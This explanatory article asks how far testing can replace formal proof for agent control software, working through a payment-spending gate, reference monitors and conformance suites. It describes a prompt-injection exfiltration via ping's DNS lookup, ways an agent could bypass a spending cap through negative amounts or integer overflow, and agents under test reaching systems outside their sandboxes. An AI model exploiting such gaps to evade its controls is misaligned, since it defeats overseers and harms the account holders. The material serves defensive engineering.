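# How far software testing can substitute for formal verification in the software that controls AI systems

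## What software controls an AI system?

Control software is the conventional code that decides, limits, records or stops what an AI system does. It matters most for AI agents, systems in which a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) works through a task by requesting actions such as reading a file, running a command or sending money. The model can only describe an action in text, which ordinary software reads before performing or refusing the action.

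Engineers have two main ways to find out whether such software does its job. They can test it by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Or they can verify it formally by writing down precisely what the program must do and having a machine check a mathematical proof that a model of the program does it for every input the proof covers. Most software is released after testing alone. Whether that is enough for control software depends on what the software must guarantee, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

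### The path of one request

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The model reads the invoice and produces a request to call a payment tool, with an amount of 400 and the supplier's account number.

This text goes to the agent framework, the program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. The framework turns the text into a structured request, which contains the name of a tool and a list of arguments. It must guarantee that the request it submits for checking is the one the tool later executes.

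The request then arrives at the gate, the part of the control software that allows or refuses each requested action. The gate applies a policy, the written rules about what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, argues that an authorised user, administrator or developer should set the policy, and that nothing the agent reads along the way should be able to widen it. Attackers can plant instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. If the invoice contains a hidden line granting the supplier unlimited payments, the model may treat it as valid, but the gate must keep applying the existing policy. The gate must also reach its decision before the action happens.

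An allowed payment needs a credential, the secret key that the bank accepts. An agent that held this key could write a short program to pay the supplier directly, bypassing the gate. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends secret injection, which keeps keys out of the environment the agent can see. This layer must guarantee that the key accompanies allowed requests and no others.

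Coding agents routinely run code they have written themselves. NVIDIA explains that checks inside the framework cannot contain this code, because the framework can monitor a tool call but not what a process started by that call does. Attackers exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. A sandbox closes the gap by limiting what every process inside it can reach, however the process started. It is built from features of the kernel (the core of the operating system) or of a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The controls that NVIDIA treats as mandatory include blocking the agent from writing files outside its working folder and from writing to its own configuration files, since those files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

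Traffic to the outside world passes through a network proxy, a relay that allows connections only to known destinations. The proxy must cover every way out, including unobvious ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but ran "ping", a command that checks whether another machine responds, without asking. Before ping contacts a machine, it looks up the machine's name over the network. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read a secret key and send it out as part of a name for ping to look up.

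A log records every request and decision, including refusals. It must be complete, and the agent must have no way to alter it, so that people investigating an incident can rely on it. The last component is the stop mechanism, which lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent. It must stop everything the agent has started, including background processes and pending payments, and nothing the agent does may delay it.

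All of these guarantees have to hold whatever the model asks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an operating system treats a program of unknown origin, without assuming that it will behave well. The gate should refuse a forbidden request whether it comes from a planted instruction, an ordinary mistake or an objective that the model's makers never intended. The model may also attack the control software itself. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached systems outside their test environments, as did agents under test at Anthropic, by the company's own disclosure.

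### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate that nobody can go around is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, developed its classic form for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson and his panel focused on the threat from malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write and run any program. An agent with command-line access is in much the same position.

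Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
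- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in all cases, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

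Anderson showed that a commercial machine of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, did not meet these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always take place. If the whole operating system counts as the monitor, it has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

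The larger a program is, the less likely it is to be entirely correct. Dijkstra (1970) observed in *Notes on Structured Programming* that if each component of a program is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* components is correct with probability of roughly *p* to the power *N*. With *p* at 0.99 and a hundred components, that is about 37%.

The question of whether testing can substitute for proof also comes from the size condition. The first volume of the study states the condition in terms of analysis and tests. In the second, Anderson equates a mechanism small enough to be shown complete, faithful to its model and correctly implemented with one "capable of being proved to be correct". The two wordings agree only if complete testing is equivalent to proof. If a set of tests can be complete in some strict sense, an engineer could satisfy Anderson's condition with tests alone; otherwise,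 the first version overstates what tests can establish.

For AI agents, the condition is harder to meet than it was on paper in 1972. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to be spread over several points, such as tool gateways and network proxies, provided that together they check every relevant action and nothing can bypass them. Security then depends on all of them, and on the operating system and the sandbox underneath. A payment gate may be only a few dozen lines of code, while Anderson already thought that validating an operating system of 100,000 instructions was virtually impossible, so there is no reason to expect the same answer about testing for both.

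### A gate for payments

The example from here on is a small gate that lets an agent make payments of up to 1,000 in total per session. The gate keeps a running total, which starts at zero. It allows a payment if the running total plus the amount is at most 1,000, and then adds the amount to the total. Otherwise it refuses the payment and leaves the total unchanged. Amounts are positive whole numbers.

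| Amount requested | Total before | Total plus amount | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | allow | 400 |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | refuse | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | allow | 1,000 |

Gates of this kind have a standard description, which *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies to tool calls. A monitor holds a state *s*. When the agent issues a call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π then labels *s′* "allow" or "block". If the label is "allow", the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. If it is "block", the monitor discards *s′* and tells the agent why. For the payment gate, the state is the running total *T*, the call is an amount *a*, Δ(*T*, *a*) is *T* + *a*, and Π allows every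 total up to 1,000.

What must this gate never do? It must never let the payments it has allowed in a session add up to more than 1,000. In symbols, let *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ be the amounts requested in a session, in order, and let *d*ₖ be 1 if the gate allows request *k* and 0 if it refuses. Then, for every *n* and every possible sequence of amounts,

*d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ ≤ 1,000.

The payment cap is a safety property, a requirement that some bad event never happens. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses an exact definition, in which any execution that violates the property does so within some finite opening stretch, and no continuation can repair the violation. If the allowed payments ever total more than 1,000, they pass the limit at a particular request, and nothing the agent does later lowers the total.

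The definition matters because Schneider proved that a mechanism that works only by watching a program run, and stopping it before it violates a policy, can enforce only safety properties. Rules about who may use which file are safety properties. So is a guarantee that no user will wait longer than a fixed time for a resource, but a guarantee that no user will wait forever is not, since any finite wait might still end. Information flow policies are not safety properties either, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in other runs, with a different secret. A monitor can at best enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading any file, which also blocks a good deal of harmless work. Testing has the same limit, since a single run can expose a broken payment cap but cannot by itself expose a leak.

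A payment gate that refuses every request satisfies the safety inequality. The full specification, the precise statement of what a program must and must not do, therefore also has to require the gate to allow a request whenever the running total plus the amount is at most 1,000.

### Tests, proofs and what they rest on

A test of the payment gate is one session with chosen amounts, such as the four requests in the table, together with a judgement on the result. Whatever supplies the judgement is the test oracle. Here the oracle is simple, because a few lines of code can add up the allowed payments and compare the sum with 1,000, but often it is harder to judge the result. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem", and note that a person has to decide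 where no automatic oracle exists. A rule that an agent must not share sensitive data has this problem, because what counts as sensitive changes with the context, and running more tests does not help if nobody can tell which ones failed.

A short proof shows that the payment gate satisfies its safety property. The running total starts at 0, which is below the limit of 1,000. If the total is at most 1,000 before a request, it is still at most 1,000 afterward, because the gate either refuses the request and leaves the total unchanged, or allows it after checking that the new total is at most 1,000. So the total never passes the limit, however many requests come. Since the total is exactly the sum of the allowed payments, the safety property holds. The proof doesn't depend on particular payment amounts, so it covers sessions that no tester would have thought of.

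But this argument is about the rule as written above, not the running program that moves the money. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running system. For a machine-checked proof about the gate's code, that includes the program that checks the proof, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Anderson already wanted compilers to be certified free of hidden entrances, or their output to be checked independently, and assumed that the hardware worked properly. The trusted base also includes the specification. If the company meant 1,000 per day but wrote 1,000 per session, the proof would still succeed and the company would lose money. Testing avoids some of these assumptions because it runs the compiled program on a real machine, which can reveal a faulty compiler. But it can't catch a wrong specification if the expected results come from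 the same document.

### Why passed tests do not add up to security

In much ordinary software, an error on one rare input is tolerable because users rarely hit it. In security, the attacker chooses the input. Calling the payment gate secure is a claim about every sequence of requests that an agent could send, so a single exception makes it false. An agent that can send requests all night is well placed to find one. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) draws a comparison with mathematics, where everyone accepts that one counterexample refutes a conjecture. A programmer whose program fails will instead plead that it went wrong only in a very special case.

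Successful examples cannot prove a program correct the way one failure proves it wrong. Dijkstra illustrated this with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, and any test will also cover a negligible fraction and may miss entire classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The payment gate has the same problem. With amounts from 1 to 1,000 and ten requests per session, there are 10³⁰ possible sessions, and a computer testing a billion every second would need some 30 trillion years to try them all.

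Even expert attackers cannot show that a system is secure by failing to break into it. The Air Force study considered "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system to test its security. A successful break-in shows that the system is insecure, but if the team fails, Anderson wrote, the only thing one can state is that "the security state of the system is unknown". At the time, no tiger team was known to have failed.

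People often quote Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, usually without the condition he attached. The remark applies when the tester treats a mechanism as a black box and sees only its inputs and outputs. Dijkstra's remedy was to use the program's structure to show that if certain cases work, then "all others must work as well". This reduces the number of tests needed, and he thought that for well-built programs it could eventually reduce the number to zero.

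## How are conformance and regression suites built?

Nobody can test every possible session of the payment gate, so a tester has to pick a few inputs and have a reason for each. In a conformance suite, the reasons come from a published specification, and each test checks that an implementation does what one sentence of the specification requires. In a regression suite, the reasons come from experience. Engineers rerun the suite after every change to check that what worked still works and that the faults they fixed have not returned.

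### From a sentence to a test

Specifications use capitalised words such as MUST and MUST NOT to mark binding sentences, which engineers call normative. The payment gate's main normative sentence could read: "The gate MUST allow a request if the running total plus the amount is at most 1,000, and MUST refuse it otherwise."

A test made from this sentence has three parts. The precondition puts the gate into a known state, such as a running total of 900. The request is the call under test, such as a payment of 100. The expected result should cover every outcome that matters, here the decision, the new total and whether the bank received a payment. A test that checks only the decision would pass a gate that replies "refused" but sends the money anyway.

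To choose the numbers, the tester first divides all possible requests into equivalence classes, groups that the specification treats alike, and takes one or two requests from each. This assumes that the program treats them alike too. Payments that fit under the limit form one class and those that don't form another. Negative amounts, fractions and text in place of a number are classes of invalid input. The tester then adds boundary values, the values immediately on either side of a border between classes, because programmers often get a comparison wrong by one. Some tests have to be negative tests, in which the only right response is a refusal.

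| Test | Total before | Request | Expected decision | Total after | A mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0 | 400 | allow | 400 | the gate refuses everything |
| Exactly at the limit | 900 | 100 | allow | 1,000 | the code has "less than" in place of "at most" |
| One over the limit | 900 | 101 | refuse | 900 | the gate compares only the single amount with 1,000 |
| Nothing left | 1,000 | 1 | refuse | 1,000 | the code treats a remaining allowance of 0 as "no limit" |
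| Refusal, then payment | 900 | 200, then 100 | refuse, then allow | 1,000 | the gate adds refused amounts to the total |
| Negative amount | 900 | −100 | refuse | 900 | the agent can lower its own total |

The normative sentence gives the wrong result for the negative amount. 900 plus −100 is 800, which is within the limit of 1,000, so a gate that follows the sentence literally will allow the request. An agent could exploit this by spending 1,000, requesting a payment of −1,000 to bring the total back to zero, and spending another 1,000. If the bank rejects the negative payment, 2,000 has left the account while the gate's total never passed the limit. The specification described amounts as positive whole numbers but had no rule for a request that breaks this description. Whoever writes the test has to notice this gap and get someone to fill it, which is a good part of the value of writing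 tests from a specification.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), a set of libraries that check an agent's actions against a policy before they run, applies this method to a whole control system. Its specifications distinguish requirements for every conforming implementation from descriptions of Microsoft's own. For example, *Agent OS Policy Engine*, which covers the component that makes the decisions, uses one marker for required behaviour and another for defaults.

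Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* ties nine test files to nine specifications. Each test carries the number of its section in its name, so a failure points to the clause that the implementation breaks. There are three levels:

- Baseline covers the policy engine and the audit log.
- Standard adds agent identity, the messages between agents, the gateway for tool calls and the adapters for different agent frameworks.
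- Advanced adds isolation of running code, signing keys sealed in hardware, and limits on how long a decision may take.

Some Baseline rules are easy to turn into tests. The policy engine must fail closed, meaning that an error during evaluation leads to a refusal and a log entry. A tester can cause an error, say with a damaged policy file, and check for both. The payment gate has no such rule, and a gate that lost its stored total might well restart from zero. The log must be tamper-evident, so each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits that entry. A test can alter an old entry and check that verification fails. Verification won't detect an action that was never logged, though, because the omission doesn't break the chain of hashes.

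Other rules are much harder to test. Microsoft requires every tool call to pass through the engine before it runs, which is Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the monitor. A test can confirm that the engine intercepts calls along each path its author knows, but it misses unknown paths, which an attacker would look for. The engine must also give the same decision for the same input and policy. Repeated runs can disprove this if any two disagree, but they can't prove it, because the decision could still depend on something else, such as the date.

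*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, reports 992 conformance tests for the toolkit across ten specifications, one specification more than Microsoft lists. It gives separate test counts for six of the ten. The audit log has 157 tests, and the policy engine, which allows or refuses actions, has 68, the fewest of the six.

Implementers run the suite themselves. To claim a conformance level, a team links to a run in which every test for that level passed, names a contact and submits an entry for a public list. The team needs at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. For the Advanced level, it must also provide evidence from the hardware and a sample of its log. The Standard level covers six specifications, but Microsoft lists its own .NET version at Standard with tests for two of them (the policy engine and identity) and its TypeScript version with tests for three.

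Summaries lose detail in the same way. The conformance page gives the toolkit's result against the Agentic Trust Framework, an outside list of 25 requirements, as "25/25 requirements". Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) finds 18 fully met and 7 partly met. One of the 7 is the record of an agent's normal behaviour, which the toolkit needs to detect changes but keeps only in memory. Microsoft labels the document an internal self-assessment, not an audit.

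The layer at which the toolkit works also limits what its tests can establish. Microsoft (2026) describes an architecture inspired by operating systems, with execution rings and an automated kill switch, but classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation. The toolkit therefore has the blind spot that NVIDIA described for checks inside the framework, and an implementation could pass all 992 tests while a permitted command-line tool sends files to a stranger. The project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, but the isolation those containers provide would need its own tests.

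### The Model Context Protocol and an IETF draft

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Its specification is in English, and the maintainers of each SDK (software development kit, the library that developers build on) translate it into code. Two SDKs can behave differently even when the maintainers of both claim compliance. A conformance suite is meant to expose these differences, but as recently as January 2026 its documentation warned that it was an unstable work in progress, according to the copy in Ecosyste.ms' *MCP Conformance Test Framework*. Carleton (2026), the Anthropic engineer who drives the testing effort, writes that the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 was the first for which the project required conformance tests.

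The Model Context Protocol project does not finalise a change to the protocol's observable behaviour until someone has written a test scenario for it and a file with a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the change. Each row names the check that tests that statement or gives a reason for leaving it out. If a change has ten MUSTs and eight are excluded, a reviewer can infer that the change is hard to test or that the test writer stopped early. If a test conflicts with the specification, the project treats the test as faulty.

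One such scenario could test a security rule from the July revision. When an agent's client program logs in to a service, it receives a one-time code from a login server and exchanges it for an access token. A client that uses several login servers can mix them up and send a legitimate server's code to an attacker's server. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore requires clients to check which server issued a response before they use the code. The test would start a login with one server, give the client a response that names another, and pass only if the client stops without sending the code anywhere.

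The project uses the results to rank official SDKs. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a pass rate of 100% for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. Each official SDK runs the suite itself and publishes the outcome. The pass rate excludes tests that the project has marked as pending, skipped or disputed, and tests of experimental features. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that the Ruby SDK has reached Tier 1, with a 100% pass rate on two versions of the specification.

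The PHP SDK is further behind. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* summarises an August 2026 audit in which the SDK's server side passed all 67 scenarios but its client side passed only 10 of 50. Of the 40 failures, all of which the maintainers had declared in advance, 38 concerned authorisation, which security depends on. The tiers weigh every scenario equally, so a client that failed ten authorisation scenarios out of fifty and nothing else would still meet the threshold for Tier 2.

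A perfect conformance score can leave out failed scenarios. *Conformance evidence*, the test record of an independent MCP server, shows that the server passed all 37 scored scenarios and that the run ended in success. The server also failed nine scenarios that the test program does not score, because they belong to an optional extension that this server has switched off. The exclusion is reasonable, but only readers who open the full record will know about it.

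In an abstract for an earlier talk, Carleton says conformance testing increases security guarantees by simulating attacks. That holds where the specification states a requirement that a simulated attack can test. The rule on tests requires security coverage only for a change's own MUSTs, and it exempts recommendations for hardening an implementation.

*Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) is stricter about the tests themselves. It addresses how a third party who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can check a set of log records from several organisations, and how to test the program that does the checking. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and has no standing as a standard. The draft expires in February 2027, and Mih leaves the algorithm for generating some of the tests to a later revision.

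Mih wants every suite to include defective records that the verifier must refuse, meaning that it reports a defect and gives no verdict. A suite that only compared verdicts would pass a verifier that never refuses anything. Each category of must-fail tests also needs a mutation probe, in which the tester removes the condition that the test is supposed to check and confirms that the test now fails. For the payment gate, the tester would delete the comparison with 1,000 and rerun the suite. If the one-over-the-limit test still passes, it doesn't check the limit. MCP requires a new scenario to pass on a reference implementation, which shows that correct code passes but not that faulty code fails.

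Mih also gives a reason to distrust agreement between programs. In one trial, two independently written constructions agreed on only a minority of their shared test cases, and the remaining disagreement came from a precondition that neither side had written down. The draft allows a language model to suggest test cases, but the expected result must come from running the fixed rules.

| | Agent Governance Toolkit | Model Context Protocol | IETF draft |
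|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests examine | policy engine, log, identity and other parts of the toolkit's design | messages between clients and servers | programs that verify agents' records |
| Link between clause and test | section number in the test's name | a row for every MUST and SHOULD in a change | an expected result derived from declared rules |
| Check on the tests | Microsoft's Python version passes all nine files | a reference implementation must pass | the test must fail once its condition is gone |
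| Standing in autumn 2026 | public preview | in force since the July revision | individual proposal |

### Known attacks as tests

Cryptography has a longer record of testing code against specifications, and that record shows the limits of checking for right answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes test vectors, which are sets of inputs with their correct outputs, for the algorithms it approves. A library that reproduces those outputs very probably has the main arithmetic right, since almost any mistake in implementing an encryption algorithm scrambles the result.

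Attackers can send inputs that a list of correct outputs does not cover. In elliptic-curve key exchange, two parties send each other a point on an agreed curve, and each combines the other's point with its own secret key. A dishonest party can send a point that is not on the curve. If the library calculates with it anyway, the response can reveal a little about the secret key, and with enough such points the attacker can work out the whole key. The library should refuse such a point, so there is no correct output to list, and only a negative test, which checks that the library refuses it, will find the fault.

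Google's *Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) turned known attacks on cryptographic libraries into tests. Its 80-odd test cases uncovered more than 40 security bugs. Bleichenbacher and Duong could recover the private key from widely used implementations of the signature algorithm DSA and of a form of elliptic-curve key exchange. People were already relying on these libraries, which must have handled ordinary inputs well enough. According to the project documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the project used unit tests (small tests of one piece of code) because software engineers already know how to use them, whereas implementing cryptography securely requires understanding decades' worth of academic literature.

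The 40 bugs are those that known attacks could find in 2016, and the count gives no estimate of how many remained. Such a suite also can't test for attacks that nobody has published, so it has to keep growing. A community now maintains Wycheproof, according to Packagist's *c2sp / wycheproof*, and the collection covers inconsistencies in specifications as well as attacks. The same approach would work for agents. For example, the leak of a secret through the "ping" command's name lookup could become a permanent test that runs the command inside the sandbox and checks that no lookup leaves it.

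### Regression suites

Within a single project, a regression suite grows in much the same way. An engineer who learns of a fault writes a test that reproduces it, confirms that the test fails, then fixes the code and checks that the test passes. The test stays in the suite permanently, so it will fail if a later change brings the fault back.

Suppose the company discovers that its gate adds refused amounts to the running total. The refusal-then-payment test reproduces this fault. The refused 200 brings the total to 1,100, and the gate then wrongly refuses the payment of 100. If the engineer had fixed the code before writing the test, nobody would have seen the test fail, so nobody would know that it can catch the fault. Seeing the test fail shows that it catches this one fault, while Mih's mutation probes run the same check for a whole category of faults.

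Microsoft applies the routine to policies for agents. It used a tool called ASSERT to generate test cases from one written requirement, that any entity with a sensitive risk tier needs verified authorisation before its data is read or changed. These cases exposed a gap in the policy. The team then froze the cases and ran them against each new version, changing one thing at a time. It counted both the permitted actions that still worked and the forbidden ones that got through, because otherwise a policy that blocks everything would score best.

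Large projects rarely wait until every test passes. They keep a baseline, which is a list of tests they expect to fail, and investigate only new failures. The PHP SDK's declared authorisation failures are such a list. Keeping a baseline is a sensible way to manage work in progress, but "no new failures" means only that nothing got worse, not that the software meets its specification. Regression tests are also narrow. A test for the leak through "ping" does not cover another command that looks up a name.

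### Letting a program choose the inputs

In all of these suites, a person must think of each case. In property-based testing, the person instead writes a general rule and a description of valid inputs, and a program generates inputs to try to break the rule. The payment gate's safety inequality is already such a rule. A second rule, that the gate allows every payment that fits, catches a gate that refuses too many payments.

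Test suites need hand-picked inputs as well as generated ones. If a gate's limit is mistakenly set to 1,001 instead of 1,000, only a total of exactly 1,001 exposes the fault. If the generator draws amounts evenly between 1 and 1,000, each request after the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on that total, so a session of ten requests finds the fault with a probability of 1 − 0.999⁹, about 0.9%. A hundred sessions find it about 59% of the time. A hand-picked test that goes one over the intended limit finds it on the first run. Practical tools improve the odds by favouring extreme values, but they cannot identify which values matter to a program without a hint from its tester or its code. Random generation is most useful for finding faults at boundaries nobody suspected.

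Someone still has to think of the properties, and language models can now do some of this. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads code and its documentation, proposes properties the code should have, and writes and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong before it writes a report. They ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on more than 100 popular Python packages and collected 984 bug reports.

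The researchers selected 50 reports and reviewed them by hand. They found that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. The model then scored all the reports, and among the top-scoring ones these shares rose to 86% and 81%. Because the researchers picked the 50 themselves, the 56% may not hold for the remaining reports. The agent looked for bugs of every kind, so the study does not measure how well the method finds security holes.

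The researchers sent five of the findings to the packages' maintainers. One concerned a function in NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, that sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. The maintainers of NumPy and two other packages merged fixes, and a fourth patch was still pending when the researchers published. The fifth report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but for some years in the Julian calendar the function returned another day. The maintainers rejected the report because the behaviour was intended and resulted from the difference between calendars. The test oracle problem therefore remains when a model serves as the oracle.

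One of the agent's own tests passed at first because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed every error. While reviewing its work, the agent noticed the problem, removed the wrapper, and found a bug.

### What a pass establishes

A pass establishes these things about the exact version that ran:

- On each input in the suite, starting from the state that the test set up, the program gave the expected result.
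- The program contains none of the mistakes that would have made one of the tests fail. For the payment gate, this rules out a limit of 1,001 and a total that includes refused amounts.
- The faults that the regression tests reproduce have not come back in the form in which engineers first met them.

It leaves these things open:

- **Untested inputs.** A gate that keeps its total in a 32-bit number can pass all six tests and still allow a payment of 2,147,483,000, because adding 900 overflows the number and produces a negative total. Some suites can exclude every fault of a given kind, but only under assumptions about how the program works.
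- **Errors in the specification.** With the cap mistakenly written per session instead of per day, an agent that opens ten sessions can spend 10,000, and every test passes.
- **Interfaces that the specification does not mention.** Two payments of 100 may arrive at the same moment, when the total is 900. If the gate checks both before it updates the total, it allows both, and 1,100 leaves the account. The specification of the payment gate has no rule for simultaneous requests, and none for a second route to the bank.
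- **Deployment settings.** The gate in production may run with another limit, an old policy file or a fallback that the tests never used. Microsoft's self-assessment lists a "no-op" policy evaluator, a stand-in for the real one, among the toolkit's fallbacks. Carleton has announced hosted tests for MCP clients and servers that are already deployed, which would narrow this gap for the protocol's own rules.
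- **Tests outside the score.** The result does not cover scenarios that the project skipped, disputed or expected to fail.

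## What does test coverage miss?

Engineers rarely know which untested inputs matter, so they measure how thoroughly a test suite exercises a program. The usual measure is coverage, the percentage of a chosen set of items that the tests reach. These items can be lines of code, decision outcomes or combinations of settings. A suite with 100% coverage can still miss a fault that depends on something outside the chosen set.

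### What each criterion demands

The payment gate is short enough to write out in full, including the check for negative amounts that its specification lacked:

```
if amount <= 0:
    refuse and stop
new_total = total + amount
if new_total <= 1000:
    total = new_total
    allow
else:
    refuse
```

**Statement coverage** is the share of executable statements that the test suite runs. Three tests reach 100% here: payments of −100, 400, and 101 on top of an earlier 900.

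**Branch coverage**, also called decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that the suite triggers. For full coverage, every "if" must be true in some test and false in another. The same three tests achieve this because each outcome in this gate leads to its own statement. Branch coverage requires more than statement coverage when an "if" has no "else". Suppose the gate also had the rule "if the payee is new, look up the human approval". One test with a new payee would run every statement in that rule, but full branch coverage would also require a test with a known payee.

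**MC/DC**, or modified condition/decision coverage, matters when one decision combines several conditions. A programmer could write the gate as a single decision that allows a payment if the amount is positive and the new total is within the limit. Branch coverage requires only one allowed payment and one refused payment. If the refused payment is the 101 on top of 900, no test tries a negative amount. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, so the suite must include the −100 as well. A decision with *n* conditions takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024. US aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical software on aircraft.

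**t-way combination coverage** is based on a program's inputs rather than its code. The tester lists the inputs and settings, picks a few values for each, and makes sure that every combination of values of any *t* of them occurs in some test. Suppose a gate has three on/off settings: human approval, a cached policy and remote logging. They have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values: one with everything off, and three with exactly two settings on. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen tests cover all pairs, while there are 1,024 combinations. In the three-setting example, no test has all three settings on, so the tests miss any fault that occurs only in that case.

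**Mutation score** measures how well a test suite detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "at most". The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "at most 1,000" to "less than 1,001" gives an equivalent mutant, since amounts are whole numbers.

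Mutation score is the most informative of these measures for the payment gate. The six tests in the earlier table leave two mutants alive. One replaces "amount <= 0" with "amount < 0" and lets through a payment of 0. The other replaces it with "amount <= 1" and wrongly refuses a payment of 1. Adding two tests, a refused payment of 0 and an allowed payment of 1, kills both. The eight tests together catch every change to a comparison, a constant or the addition if the change alters how the gate handles ordinary amounts.

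### A flawed gate with a perfect score

One version of the gate, mentioned earlier, stores its numbers as 32-bit signed integers, a common choice. The largest such number is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, adding 1 to it "wraps around" to −2,147,483,648 with no error message.

All eight tests still pass, with full statement and branch coverage. But an agent can spend its 1,000 and then request 2,147,483,000. The true sum, 2,147,484,000, is too large to store, so the computer stores −2,147,483,296 instead. Because that is less than 1,000, the gate allows the payment. It also keeps the negative number as its new total, so it would allow a further payment of 2,147,483,647, which would bring the total to 351. The agent would then have moved about 4.3 billion, and the gate's total would still leave it 649 to spend.

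How likely is a tester to stumble on this? With 1,000 already spent, the sum wraps for every amount from 2,147,482,648 to 2,147,483,647, which is exactly 1,000 amounts out of about 2³¹. A single random amount finds the fault with a probability of 1,000/2³¹, or about one in 2.1 million. For a million random amounts, the probability is

1 − (1 − 1,000/2³¹)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.466) ≈ 37%.

The number of dangerous amounts equals the total already spent. The chances in the table assume that the tester resets the gate to the same total before testing each amount.

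| Already spent | Amounts that wrap | Chance that a million random amounts find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 500 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |

When nothing has been spent, no single amount exposes the fault, because adding an amount to zero gives the same amount, which the computer can store. A tester who tries each of the two billion amounts on a newly started gate will therefore see a correct decision every time.

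Longer sessions help less than one might expect. If the tester starts from zero and sends a million random amounts in one session, nearly all of them are far above 1,000, so the gate refuses them and its total stays at zero. A huge payment can wrap the sum only after a small one has gotten through. An attacker who knows how computers store integers needs only those two requests, but the random session has only about a 4% chance of producing both in the right order. Drawing amounts between 1 and 1,000 is worse. It fills up the total easily, but no sum ever exceeds 2,000, so no number of sessions will find the fault.

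Almost every test runs the line containing the faulty addition. Code-based coverage criteria measure which parts of the program the tests run, but this fault depends on the gate's stored total and the incoming amount. Combination coverage tests combinations of the two, but only using values the tester has listed. With stored totals of 0, 900 and 1,000 and amounts of −100, 1 and 400, nine tests cover every pair and miss the fault. Adding 2,147,483,647 to the list of amounts exposes it at totals of 900 and 1,000. Someone has to suspect that very large numbers are a problem before putting one on the list.

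Comparing the amount with 1,000 minus the total fixes the flaw, because the total is always between 0 and 1,000 and so the subtraction can't wrap. The repaired gate has the same branches as the flawed one, so the same tests produce the same coverage report for both.

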